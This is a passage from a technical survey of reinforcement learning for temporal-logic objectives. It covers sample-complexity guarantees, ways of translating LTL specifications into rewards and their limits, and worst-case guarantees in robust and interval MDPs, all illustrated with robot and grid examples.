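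A limit on time is not always enough. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study tasks such as visiting a set of delivery points again and again, with the highest possible probability, while also returning to a charger again and again with probability at least q. They use a bound B on the transient time, the expected number of steps before a run enters the states that it will keep revisiting. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the samples needed for each pair of state and action are:

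- B/ε² for reaching a target;
- 1/p + B/ε² for visiting a target again and again, where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities.

Wagner and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds, so the 1/p term is unavoidable. B cannot replace it. For example, a robot at a dock might have two buttons. One summons a charger for a single step with probability p, and the other does nothing. Whichever button the robot keeps pressing, it settles into its long-run behaviour within a step, so B is at most 1. Yet the robot needs about 1/p presses to find out which button works. The two terms correspond to the two steps of the computation for a known MDP. The agent needs the 1/p samples to find the end components and the B/ε² samples to estimate the probabilities of reaching them.

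The constraint also changes the best policy. Suppose that leaving the dock leads to the target or to a forbidden state with equal probability, and that the probability of reaching the forbidden state must be at most 0.1. Under the best policy, the robot leaves with probability 0.2. No memoryless policy can achieve this, because if the robot has the same nonzero chance of leaving at each step, it will almost surely leave eventually. Instead, it must choose at random once, at the start, whether to leave or to stay forever, with probability 0.8 of staying.

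### Guarantees without a date

An algorithm can also work without such knowledge if we drop the requirement of a fixed N. One option is to limit regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one over all its attempts. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a "regret-free" algorithm for LTL, meaning that the average shortfall per attempt tends to 0. Palasamudram and colleagues object that this still permits infinitely many bad policies. For example, an agent could use a terrible policy on attempts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever. Only 20 of the first million attempts would be bad, and the average shortfall would still tend to 0.

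Asymptotic convergence instead requires the value of the agent's policy to approach V* with probability 1. Le and colleagues (2024) achieved this for LTL by translating formulas into average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues work directly with reachability, to which other omega-regular properties reduce, and prove the stronger result that, with probability 1, every policy their algorithm outputs after some stage is exactly optimal.

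Their algorithm guesses p_min and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k it sets the guess, the tolerance ε and the failure rate δ all to 1/2^k, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates a number of runs, N_k. It mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but with some fixed probability it acts at random, so it never stops trying everything. A run ends at the target, or when the agent appears to be stuck in an end component. To decide that it is stuck, the agent must have tried the actions there often enough to rule out an unseen exit, if the current guess is right.
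2. It estimates each transition probability as the observed frequency minus a safety margin. If an action led to the target in 60 of 100 tries and to a dead end in the other 40, a margin of 0.1 gives estimates of 0.5 and 0.3 and leaves 0.2 unassigned.
3. It collapses each end component into a single state. Without this step, the states in a loop that never reaches the target could keep each other's upper bounds at 1 for ever.
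4. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the best value of each state. The lower bound counts the unassigned probability as failure and the upper bound counts it as success, so the action in step 2 gets bounds of 0.5 and 0.7.
5. It outputs a policy that takes the actions with the highest upper bounds.

If the true p_min is 0.001, the guess is too high until stage 10, when it falls to 1/1,024. From then on, given enough simulations, the policy of stage k has a value within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance 1/2^k is below that gap, only optimal policies qualify. The failure probabilities of the later stages have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

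The agent is not given p_min or the gap, so it cannot tell when it has passed the decisive stage. If its policy has stayed the same for ten stages, it may have found the best one, or it may not yet have sampled a rare transition that would change the policy. The algorithm does not contradict the result of Alur and colleagues because, although it outputs finitely many bad policies in each environment, no single N bounds their number across all environments of a given size.

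The decisive stage can also be extremely late in the worst case. Palasamudram and colleagues show that, when all probabilities are fractions, the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|)

where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities of any one action. For a grid with six cells, four actions and probabilities in tenths, this comes to about 10⁻⁶⁶, and the tolerance does not fall below it until stage 220.

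### Tests of the staged algorithm

Palasamudram and colleagues write that the number of simulations the proof requires, N_k, is "astronomically large and cannot be used". The number is so large because the proof assumes only that a single run meets the rarest transition with probability at least (μp_k/|A|)^|S|, where μ is the probability of acting at random and p_k is the current guess. With six states, four actions and μ = 0.5, this bound is about 1 in 280 trillion at stage 5. Their program instead lets N_k grow with k² and with the number of states found so far, so the theorem does not strictly cover the tests.

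The tests used nine standard models, mostly of network protocols and randomised algorithms, with ten trials on each. The learned policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On the dining philosophers model, the gap between the lower and upper bounds began to narrow only around stage 16. The policies were therefore good long before the algorithm could have shown it, and the experimenters could tell only because they knew the true values. The number of samples used ranged from 55 on a model with seven states to about 569 million on a network protocol model with 1,038 states. The Zeroconf model adds little evidence, because its best value is close to 0 and any policy scores about as well as the best.

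Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, later obtained asymptotic convergence without estimating any transition probabilities. Their method adapts Q-learning, a classical algorithm that keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state and action. Here the number estimates the probability of reaching the target after taking a in s. It is 1 at the target and 0 at dead ends, and after each observed step from s to s′ the agent moves it a fraction α of the way towards the best value at s′:

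Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Ordinary Q-learning discounts future rewards, and its convergence proof relies on the discount factor. Chang and Bansal replace that factor with 1 − 1/T, where T is the longest expected run length over all starting states and policies. T has to be finite, so they assume no end components outside the target and the dead ends. The door problem meets this condition with T = 1/p. The method therefore converges there for every p, but for small p the factor is so close to 1 that the proof guarantees only very slow progress.

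The agent doesn't need to know T or p_min, but meeting the assumption about end components can still require some knowledge of the MDP. Chang and Bansal note that one can first collapse the end components of any MDP, and they did so for three of the nine models before training. Collapsing them requires the graph of possible transitions, and an agent that has only samples cannot be sure that a loop has no exit.

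They also reran the staged algorithm on the same nine models. Within 36 hours, its estimate of the best value became accurate to within 0.01 and stayed so on only two models, while the better version of their own method achieved this on all nine. The result is consistent with the earlier tests, which measured how good the policies were. The rerun measured the midpoint between the two bounds, which can be far off even when the policy is already optimal.

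On the six models whose best value is 1, the new method needed between 5 and 215 samples. After each run it replays the steps backwards, and the first update of an entry copies the value of the next state, so one successful run can write a 1 back to the start. That estimate is correct when the true value is 1, but a successful run could also write a 1 when the true value is 0.55. On the two models with best values of about 0.55 and 0.5, the method took about 10,000 and 10 million samples. The version without backward replay has the same convergence guarantee, but on one model its error was still 1.0, the largest possible, after 280 million samples.

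### Ordinary environments

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case. They show that no N works for all environments of a given size, although each individual environment with a fixed p has some N that works. They do not show that hard environments are common or that policies learned in ordinary ones are bad, and good policies appeared early on the nine test models. In many of those models, however, the random events are coin tosses that a designer added, with probabilities nowhere near 10⁻¹². Environments with rare, irreversible accidents are closer to the door problem, and they are also where people most want to use "always" in a specification.

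In such an environment, a finite test can support only a claim about a finite stretch of use. Suppose that the warehouse robot slips with the same unknown probability at every step, independently of the past. After N steps without a slip, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that this probability is below about 3/N. For this bound to keep the risk of a slip over the next H steps below 5%, N has to be about 60 times H. One day of use therefore requires about sixty days of testing without a slip, and a year of use requires about sixty years of testing.

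## Translating a temporal specification into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, so an engineer who has written a formula still has to turn it into rewards. Alur and colleagues describe the usual route in four steps: translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards to the combined transitions, and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. Attaching rewards is the hardest step because the policy with the highest total reward should also have the highest satisfaction probability V, and the engineer has to choose the rewards without knowing the transition probabilities.

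### Automata, products and reward machines

For the warehouse formula G ¬ledge ∧ G F delivered ("never on the ledge, and deliver again and again"), an automaton needs only two states, "fine" and "failed". It starts in "fine" and reads the labels of each state that the robot enters. On reading "ledge", it moves to "failed" and stays there. On reading "delivered" in "fine", it stays in "fine" and takes a transition that the designer has marked as accepting. The run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often. An automaton with this rule is called a Büchi automaton.

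The product is a larger MDP in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. A program can simulate the product without knowing any transition probabilities. It only has to take a step in the environment, look up the labels and update the automaton.

Rewards, like policies, must depend on the automaton's state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the car's reward depends only on the current transition and its score is the long-run average reward per step. A car that visits the station once and then stays at home forever gets the same average as a car that never leaves home, because their runs differ in only a few steps. A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each transition, can distinguish these runs because the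 reward may also depend on the machine's state. Here the states are "not yet", "once" and "more than once", and the machine outputs a reward of 1 for every step in "once".

Discounted rewards without memory can fail too. In an example from Littman and colleagues, a robot should reach a goal without first touching a bad state. Action a₁ passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, so its V is 0. Action a₂ leaves the robot stuck in a bad state forever with probability p and otherwise leads to the goal, so its V is 1 − p. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the penalty for each step in a bad state is r, and the discount factor is 0.8. The expected discounted number of bad steps is then 1 for a₁ and 5p for a₂. If p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes a₂ the better choice, but if p = 0.3, no penalty does, because raising r lowers the return of a₂ more than that of a₁.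 A reward machine that rewards reaching the goal only if the robot has touched no bad state makes a₂ better for every p below 1.

### Why the automaton should be limit-deterministic

A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express every formula. It cannot express F G up ("the pendulum eventually stays up for ever"), because it would have to recognise the last fall without seeing what follows. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular property. They accept runs using pairs of transition sets (B, G). A run satisfies the property if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often.

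Sadigh and colleagues (2014) proposed picking one Rabin pair, penalising B and rewarding G. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample on a grid of four cells. The action "go" takes the agent from its current cell to one of the two neighbouring cells, for example with probability 0.5 each, and "rest" keeps it where it is. The formula allows the agent to settle for ever in either neighbour of its starting cell and forbids the fourth cell. Going once and then resting has a V of 1. But each neighbour has its own Rabin pair, so an agent rewarded for only one of them will leave the other to look for it and may land in the forbidden cell. Its V is 2/3, whichever pair the engineer picked.

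A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the choice of a pair. It has an initial part without accepting transitions and a deterministic final part, and it moves from the first to the second by a guess. For F G up, the guess is "from now on the pendulum stays up", and any later fall leads to a rejecting state. The agent makes the guess as an extra action. It does not have to predict chance events, because it can wait until it is in an end component where it can keep the pendulum up for ever. With a suitable automaton of this kind, the best V in the product therefore equals the best V for the formula. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls Büchi automata with this property "good-for-MDP".

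Even a good automaton does not determine what the rewards should be. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies when each accepting transition gives a reward of 1. The first is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second takes one at every step; otherwise it never takes one. The second policy has the higher long-run average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.1, but it satisfies the specification with probability only 0.5, while the first satisfies it with probability 1. The average reward depends on how often the robot delivers, but G F delivered requires only that it never stops delivering.

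### What discounting does to "eventually"

Discounting adds a preference for speed. Suppose that route A reaches the goal surely in 100 steps and route B reaches it in 10 steps with probability 0.9, and otherwise never. For "eventually reach the goal", A has a V of 1 and B has a V of 0.9. If reaching the goal pays 1 and the discount factor is γ, the agent values A at γ¹⁰⁰ and B at 0.9 × γ¹⁰:

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's choice |
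|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.31 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.81 | B |
| 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.88 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.891 | A |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.899 | A |

The agent picks A only if γ⁹⁰ is above 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.9988. If A took 1,000 steps, or if B succeeded with probability 0.99, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999. The threshold depends on the routes' lengths and success probabilities, which the engineer does not know.

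Jothimurugan and colleagues show that no discount factor γ is safe in every environment. In their example from earlier, the agent chooses between a single try that succeeds with probability 0.5 and waiting, which moves it to the target with probability ε at each step. If each step at the target gives a reward of 1, their formulas for the two values imply that the agent waits only when ε > (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, it rejects waiting whenever ε is below about 0.0101, even though waiting is certain to succeed eventually.

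### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues proved that replacing the example's simple reward with a more elaborate one cannot solve this problem. They considered translations that take the formula, the states, the actions and the labels, but not the transition probabilities, and return a reward machine and a discount factor. They required that, for every choice of probabilities, the policies that maximise the discounted reward also maximise V. No translation meets this requirement for "eventually reach the target" or for safety properties.

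The proof uses nearly the same environment. Action a₁ leads to the target with probability p₁, and action a₂ leads to a waiting state with an exit to the target.

1. Set p₁ to 1 and the probability of the exit to 0. Only a₁ reaches the target, so the reward machine must score a₁ above a₂ by some margin m.
2. If no reward exceeds 1, everything after step t adds at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to a score. Choose t so large that this is well below m.
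3. Lower p₁ to slightly below 1, and give the exit a positive probability so small that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. The scores barely change, so a₁ still wins.
4. But V is now p₁ for a₁ and 1 for a₂.

The argument does not depend on the reward machine being finite, so unlimited memory would not help. Under discounting, a very long wait and an endless one have nearly equal value, but only the first satisfies "eventually".

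The theorem covers only translations that leave the environment unchanged, so Alur and colleagues also considered ones that alter it. Their "step-wise sampling-based reduction" may add states, actions and random moves, as long as a program can simulate each step in the new environment with at most one step in the old one. A reduction is robust if nearly optimal policies in the new environment yield nearly optimal policies in the old one. Engineers need robustness because finite training produces nearly optimal policies at best. Alur and colleagues proved that no robust reduction to discounted rewards exists for safety, and they state the same for reachability.

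The proof relies on the discontinuity at probability 0. Suppose a robot on a platform must always be safe, and can either stay where it is or jump. In environment M, the platform never gives way and every jump ends in a fall, so staying has a V of 1. In environment M′, the platform gives way with probability δ at each step, and a jump lands in a permanently safe place with probability δ. Staying forever now has a V of 0, so the best policy is to jump.

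Discounted values change only slightly when transition probabilities change slightly, so for small δ, the best policy for the translated M′ is also nearly optimal for the translated M. A robust reduction would turn this policy into a nearly optimal one for M, but the resulting policy jumps and so has a V of 0 in M. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reduction could succeed if it took an unlimited number of old steps per new step.

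### Rewards that are right for a parameter close enough to 1

Despite the theorems, an engineer can still fix a parameter and hope that it suits the environment. Hahn and colleagues add an exit to the product. Each accepting transition leads to the exit with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of reaching the exit. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it almost surely, however rare those transitions are, which removes the bias towards frequent deliveries.

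A run with finitely many accepting transitions may also reach the exit, though. Suppose that a robot makes 100 deliveries and then stops for ever. Its V for G F delivered is 0, but with ζ = 0.99 it reaches the exit with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. It beats a robot that delivers for ever with probability 0.5 and otherwise never starts. Hahn and colleagues bound the error for a memoryless policy:

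V ≤ probability of reaching the exit ≤ V + (1 − ζ) f

where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters its final loop. The best policy for the exit is also best for the formula if (1 − ζ) f is always smaller than the gap between the best and second-best V. With f up to 100 and a gap of 0.01, ζ has to exceed 0.9999. Both numbers depend on the unknown probabilities.

A high ζ also makes rewards rare. At 0.9999, the robot completes 10,000 deliveries on average before it receives a reward. If some policy has a V of 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, since only policies with a V of 1 reach the exit with probability 1. But in one of Hahn and colleagues' tests, Q-learning correctly estimated the value of a policy with a V of 0 only when ζ reached 0.9999.

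*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses discounted rewards with two discount factors. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts later rewards by γ₁. Every other step gives no reward and discounts later rewards by γ₂. If γ₂ is close to 1, k accepting visits give a total reward of about 1 − γ₁ᵏ, which is the same as the probability of reaching the exit when ζ = γ₁.

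The discount factor γ₂ has to approach 1 faster than γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a robot that is certain to deliver once every 100 steps earns only about 0.51, counted from its first delivery. A robot that has a 0.9 probability of delivering at every step and a 0.1 probability of never delivering earns 0.9. Raising γ₂ to 0.999999 lifts the reliable robot to 0.99. Bozkurt and colleagues write that a policy with maximal reward "effectively maximizes" the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only for discount factors above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

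"Eventual discounting", which Jothimurugan and colleagues credit to Voloshin and colleagues (2023), discounts only at steps that earn a reward, so waiting does not reduce later rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that it preserves optimal behaviour, but Le and colleagues count it among the translations that generally need a suitable discount factor. The example of the robot with 100 deliveries supports Le and colleagues, because with a factor of 0.99 that robot again scores 0.63 and outscores the robot with a V of 0.5.

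Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because users cannot tell how to set the key parameters and training takes too many samples. Setting ζ or γ₂ higher to be safe makes training take even more samples.

### Long-run average reward

A finite delay in reaching the goal does not reduce the long-run average reward. Alur and colleagues give a reward machine for "eventually reach the goal" whose reward is 0 per step before the goal and 1 per step afterwards. The average is 1 on every run that reaches the goal and 0 on every other run, so the expected average equals V. Routes A and B score 1 and 0.9, and no discount factor is needed. A similar machine works for safety.

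The same approach fails for G F delivered if the machine's only input is labels. Any such machine has to give more reward for constant deliveries than for none. A robot that delivers once in a million steps then gets almost as little reward as one that never delivers, and therefore less than a robot that delivers constantly with probability 0.99.

Le and colleagues solved this by letting the machine take states and actions as input as well. Suppose first that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. The engineer searches the product for loops in which the run almost surely satisfies the formula, and fixes one action for each state of a loop. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows these actions, however rare the deliveries are, and 0 forever once the robot deviates. The fixed actions are necessary because a delivery loop can contain a dock where the robot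 could stand idle, and a machine that rewarded the robot merely for being in the loop would reward idling too.

If the engineer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a list of every transition observed so far and recalculates the loops from it. A newly discovered transition can restore rewards after a deviation. With probability 1, the list eventually contains every possible outcome of the actions that the robot keeps taking, so a loop that gives rewards forever is real. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its V, and that some policy's average reward equals the best V. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best therefore has a V within ε of the best.

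Average reward has the same jump at probability 0 as the formula, so this does not contradict the theorem about robust reductions, and average reward has no PAC guarantee. Le and colleagues' algorithm instead solves a series of discounted problems, with discount factor 1 − 1/k and tolerance 1/k at stage k. As with the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, with probability 1 every policy after some unknown stage is optimal. For routes A and B, the discount factor crosses the threshold at stage 855.

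The list of transitions can make the machine very large. A six-cell grid with four actions and a two-state automaton has 288 conceivable transitions in the product, so the list could have up to 2²⁸⁸ different contents. When the engineer knows which transitions are possible, the machine is only as large as the automaton.

The translation finds the policies the specifier wanted, but it can rank the others oddly. In a known environment, a robot that delivers forever using actions other than the fixed ones has a V of 1 but an average reward of 0. The machine also refers to particular cells and moves, so using the same formula in another warehouse requires a new machine.

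### Operators that expire or fade

Specifiers can also change the formula to suit the rewards. Littman and colleagues do this with geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), whose operators expire at random. "Eventually" fails if it expires before the event, and "always" succeeds if it expires before a violation. They compile a GLTL formula into a "specification MDP", which resembles an automaton but has random transitions for the expiry, and combine it with the environment as in the standard route.

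Expiry makes "always" learnable by limiting the effect of small errors. If "always off the ledge" expires with probability e after each safe step and the slip probability is q, the score is

(1 − q) e / (q + e − qe)

An error in the estimate of q changes this score by at most 1/e times that error. With e = 0.001, knowing q to within 0.00005 gives the score to within 0.05. For plain "always", no level of accuracy in q short of exactness can guarantee this, because the score jumps at probability 0.

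The new formula is weaker because a robot can satisfy the expiring "always" and still drive over the ledge one step after it expires. With an expiry probability of e = 0.001 per step, the operator lasts 1,000 steps on average, but in about 1% of cases it expires within the first ten. A fixed deadline is therefore better for keeping a robot safe through a 1,000-step shift, while expiry suits a job of unpredictable length.

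For "eventually", an expiry probability of 0.01 gives routes A and B scores of about 0.37 and 0.81, just as a discount factor of 0.99 did, so the agent again picks B. Under GLTL this is the correct choice, because the specifier has asked for the robot to reach the goal before a random deadline. If they only wanted it to arrive at some point, the error is now in the formula instead of the rewards, and a reader has at least a chance of noticing it there.

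Discounted linear temporal logic (LTL) gives each run a score that falls the later a required event occurs. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, this allows a direct translation into discounted rewards. When operators have different discount factors, however, the best policy may need infinite memory. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) avoids this by using the same factor for every operator.

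If all requirements share one discount factor γ, the specifier has to treat them as equally urgent. Suppose that "eventually" scores γᵗ for success at step t, and that a violation at step t lowers the score for "always" from 1 to 1 − γᵗ. A factor of 0.99 may be reasonable for deliveries that should take about 100 steps, but a robot that falls off the ledge at step 1,000 still scores 0.99996 on "always off the ledge". If the factor were close enough to 1 for that fall to matter, the robot would be almost indifferent between a delivery in 10 steps and one in 100.

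### Objectives that a finite beginning nearly settles

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain why objectives of this kind are learnable. An objective here is any rule that gives each infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For a single reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by γ = 0.99 per step, H is 459 when ε = 0.01. Plain "eventually" is not uniformly continuous, because for any H, two runs can share their first H steps and then one can reach the goal at step H + 1, scoring 1, while the other never reaches it and scores 0.

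Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective can be learned with a PAC guarantee. They cut each run off after H steps, score it as if one fixed state and action repeated forever afterwards, and apply a known algorithm for fixed-length tasks. However, their proof treats every possible history of up to H steps as a separate state. On a six-cell grid with four actions, 459 steps allow more than 10⁶⁰⁰ histories. The theorem therefore guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but not that the number is practical. Much faster algorithms exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

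An objective is computable if a program can approximate the score of any run as closely as desired. The program must produce each approximation after reading only finitely many steps, so a computable objective is also uniformly continuous. This means that for any error tolerance, there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine its score to within that tolerance. Another program can calculate H from the tolerance. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that discounted reward machines, GLTL, and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with fixed γ₁ and γ₂ all have PAC guarantees.

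These guarantees apply to the substitute objective. In the door problem, with p = 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.99, even the best policy scores about 0.0001, so a policy that presses only the jamming button counts as nearly optimal at a tolerance of 0.05. For the best policy to score 0.95, the engineer has to set 1 − γ to about p/20, which requires knowing p. At the same tolerance, H is then about 60/p, or 60 million steps.

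## Environments known only within limits or seen only in part

In many of the settings above, the engineer does not know the exact probabilities but can often put limits on them. Tests on similar floors might show that the robot slips with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002 per ledge step. The probability that a policy satisfies the specification can then differ between environments within these limits, so the specification has to state in which of them it should hold.

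### Chance and ignorance

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about it. A car that accelerates with the same force does not reach exactly the same speed every time, and more data cannot remove that variation. But if an engineer knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, a better measurement will narrow the range.

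The ledge involves both chance and ignorance. Whether the robot slips on its next step is chance, but the engineer also knows only that the slip probability is between 0.0005 and 0.002. An ordinary MDP represents only the chance. If the engineer enters the midpoint, 0.00125, the calculated probability that the robot survives 1,000 ledge steps is 0.29. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.14, to 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.61.

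A requirement to survive 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.5 therefore holds in some of these environments and fails in others. The specifier can demand that it hold in all of them, or in most of them. "Most" makes sense only with a probability distribution over environments. Suilen, Badings and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain weather in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Past weather data supply such a distribution, and an engineer can ask for a policy that copes with 99% of that distribution. Without such data, specifiers usually demand that the requirement hold in all the environments.

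### The worst case over a set of environments

A robust MDP replaces the transition function P with a set 𝒫 of transition functions. Writing V(π, P) for the satisfaction probability of policy π in environment P, the best guarantee that any policy can give is

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) )

The agent has to commit to one policy for the whole set of environments. In the door problem, any policy's values in the two environments add up to 1, so the highest value a policy can guarantee in both is 0.5.

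In an interval MDP, the most common kind of robust MDP, each transition's probability has a lower and an upper limit. The probabilities of an action's outcomes must still add up to 1, which can rule out part of an interval. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action has two outcomes with limits [0.5, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first outcome can't have a probability below 0.6, because the second can have at most 0.4.

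Robust value iteration computes the best guarantee for reaching a goal. One can think of it as a game in which an opponent picks the worst permitted probabilities:

1. Give the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each state and action, find the opponent's best choice. Start every possible next state at its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability, filling up the next states with the lowest values first.
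3. Set the value of each state to that of its best action against this opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

A lecture on uncertain MDPs, on the website of the model checker PRISM, applies this to the six-cell grid from earlier, with some probabilities now uncertain. From the start, "south" leads to the goal with probability 0.39 to 0.41, to a dead end with 0.49 to 0.51, and to the cell east of the start with 0.09 to 0.11. After one round, the start has value 0.39 and the cell to its east 0.46. In the next round, the lower limits for "south" add up to 0.97. Of the remaining 0.03, 0.02 goes to the dead end and 0.01 to the eastern cell, so "south" has value 0.10 × 0.46 + 0.39 = 0.436. "East", which still works with probability 0.6, has value 0.4 × 0.39 + 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.432. In later rounds "east" has the higher value, and the value of the start converges to 0.46, compared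 with 0.5 when the probabilities were known.

### Limits that include 0

Over infinitely many steps, whether an interval includes 0 matters most. Suppose the robot keeps moving along the ledge forever and its slip probability is fixed somewhere between 0 and 0.002. The V of G ¬ledge ("never over the edge") jumps from 1 when the slip probability is exactly 0 to 0 when it is any higher. The guarantee is therefore 0, and narrowing the interval to [0, 10⁻¹²] does not improve it. Over 1,000 steps, however, narrowing the interval from [0, 0.002] to [0, 0.0001] raises the guarantee from 0.14 to 0.90.

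Suilen and colleagues note that methods for robust MDPs often assume that every environment in the set allows the same transitions. Each interval then either has a lower limit above 0 or contains only 0. This avoids the jump, but only if the engineer knows which transitions are possible.

### Probabilities that stay fixed and probabilities that change

Limits on a probability also do not specify whether it stays the same throughout a run. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is "heads, then tails". If the probability of heads is a fixed number p, the requirement is met with probability p(1 − p), which is between 0.24 and 0.25. If the probability of heads may change at each toss, the requirement is met with probability p₁(1 − p₂), which ranges from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

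The two readings can lead to different policies. In the PRISM lecture, the agent can choose between a task equivalent to these two tosses and an alternative that succeeds with probability 0.2. The tosses give the better guarantee if the coin stays the same for both, but the alternative does if the coin can change between them.

Whether to treat an unknown probability as fixed or varying depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) compares a delivery drone with a dented blade, which drifts with an unknown but constant probability, to a drone in the wind, whose drift probability varies. Other cases fall in between. If a city has declared no-fly zones but not yet installed monitors in them, the chance of detection there is undetermined at first and becomes fixed later.

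Sometimes it makes no difference whether an unknown probability is fixed or may change at each step. The worst case for surviving 1,000 ledge steps is a slip probability of 0.002 at every step either way. It does make a difference for "heads, then tails", because the worst case is a low chance of heads on the first toss and a high chance on the second, which requires the probability to change.

The usual computation for temporal formulas assumes that probabilities can change, even if the specifier meant them to be fixed. In the product with the automaton, the coin has separate states before and after the first toss, and the opponent may pick a different probability in each. The resulting guarantee of 0.16 is still valid for a fixed coin, but the true worst case is 0.24. The PRISM lecture describes fixed probabilities as possibly more realistic but hard to compute with.

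### Independence between states

In step 2 of robust value iteration, the opponent chooses probabilities separately for each state and action. This gives the exact worst case only if the probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for another, an assumption called (s, a)-rectangularity. Real causes often affect several places at once. Suppose the robot passes two spots on the ledge, and a draught makes it slip with probability w at one and 0.1 − w at the other, where w is between 0 and 0.1. It gets past both with probability (1 − w)(0.9 + w), which is never below 0.9. A model that records only that each slip probability is between 0 and 0.1 gives a worst case of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Over ten laps, the guaranteed probability of getting past both spots every time is 0.35 if the model includes the link between them and 0.12 if it doesn't.

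Keeping such links makes the problem much harder. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and colleagues for discounted rewards and fixed probabilities. If the set of environments is convex and the probabilities are independent, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, and computing a policy's guarantee takes polynomial time. With arbitrary links, the best policy may need to randomise and use the whole history, and computing the guarantee is NP-hard. History helps because what happens at one spot is evidence about w, and so about the risk at the other spot.

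If a model links the probabilities of different actions in the same state, it must also specify whether the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing those probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One earns 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and the other earns 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. An opponent who sees the action can reduce the expected reward to 55 by setting x to 0.9 for the first action or 0.1 for the second. An opponent who does not see it does best with x = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 75.

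### Exact guarantees for omega-regular properties

*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that decide, for omega-regular properties, whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 against every choice by the opponent. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 follow-up by largely the same group, shows how to compute the exact value of the best guarantee when it is below 1. The follow-up assumes independence, changing probabilities, and sets defined by linear inequalities, which include intervals. It proves that the agent and the opponent both have memoryless, deterministic optimal policies in the product with the automaton.

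Their algorithm starts from any such policy for the agent and improves it in rounds:

1. Find the end components in which the opponent can keep the run and make it violate the property with probability 1.
2. Use linear programs to compute the opponent's best chance of reaching one of them from each state. Subtracting this from 1 gives the policy's guarantee there.
3. Wherever another action promises a higher guarantee after one step, switch to it and return to step 1.
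4. If there is no such action, look at each group of states with the same guarantee below 1. If the agent could satisfy the property with probability 1 from some of them as long as the run stays in the group, switch to the policy that does so and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

The warehouse robot shows why step 4 is necessary. Suppose the current policy idles at both the bay and the desk, and the property is "deliver again and again". Both states have a guarantee of 0, so a single step from one to the other appears to gain nothing. The algorithm finds the delivery loop only by considering both states together.

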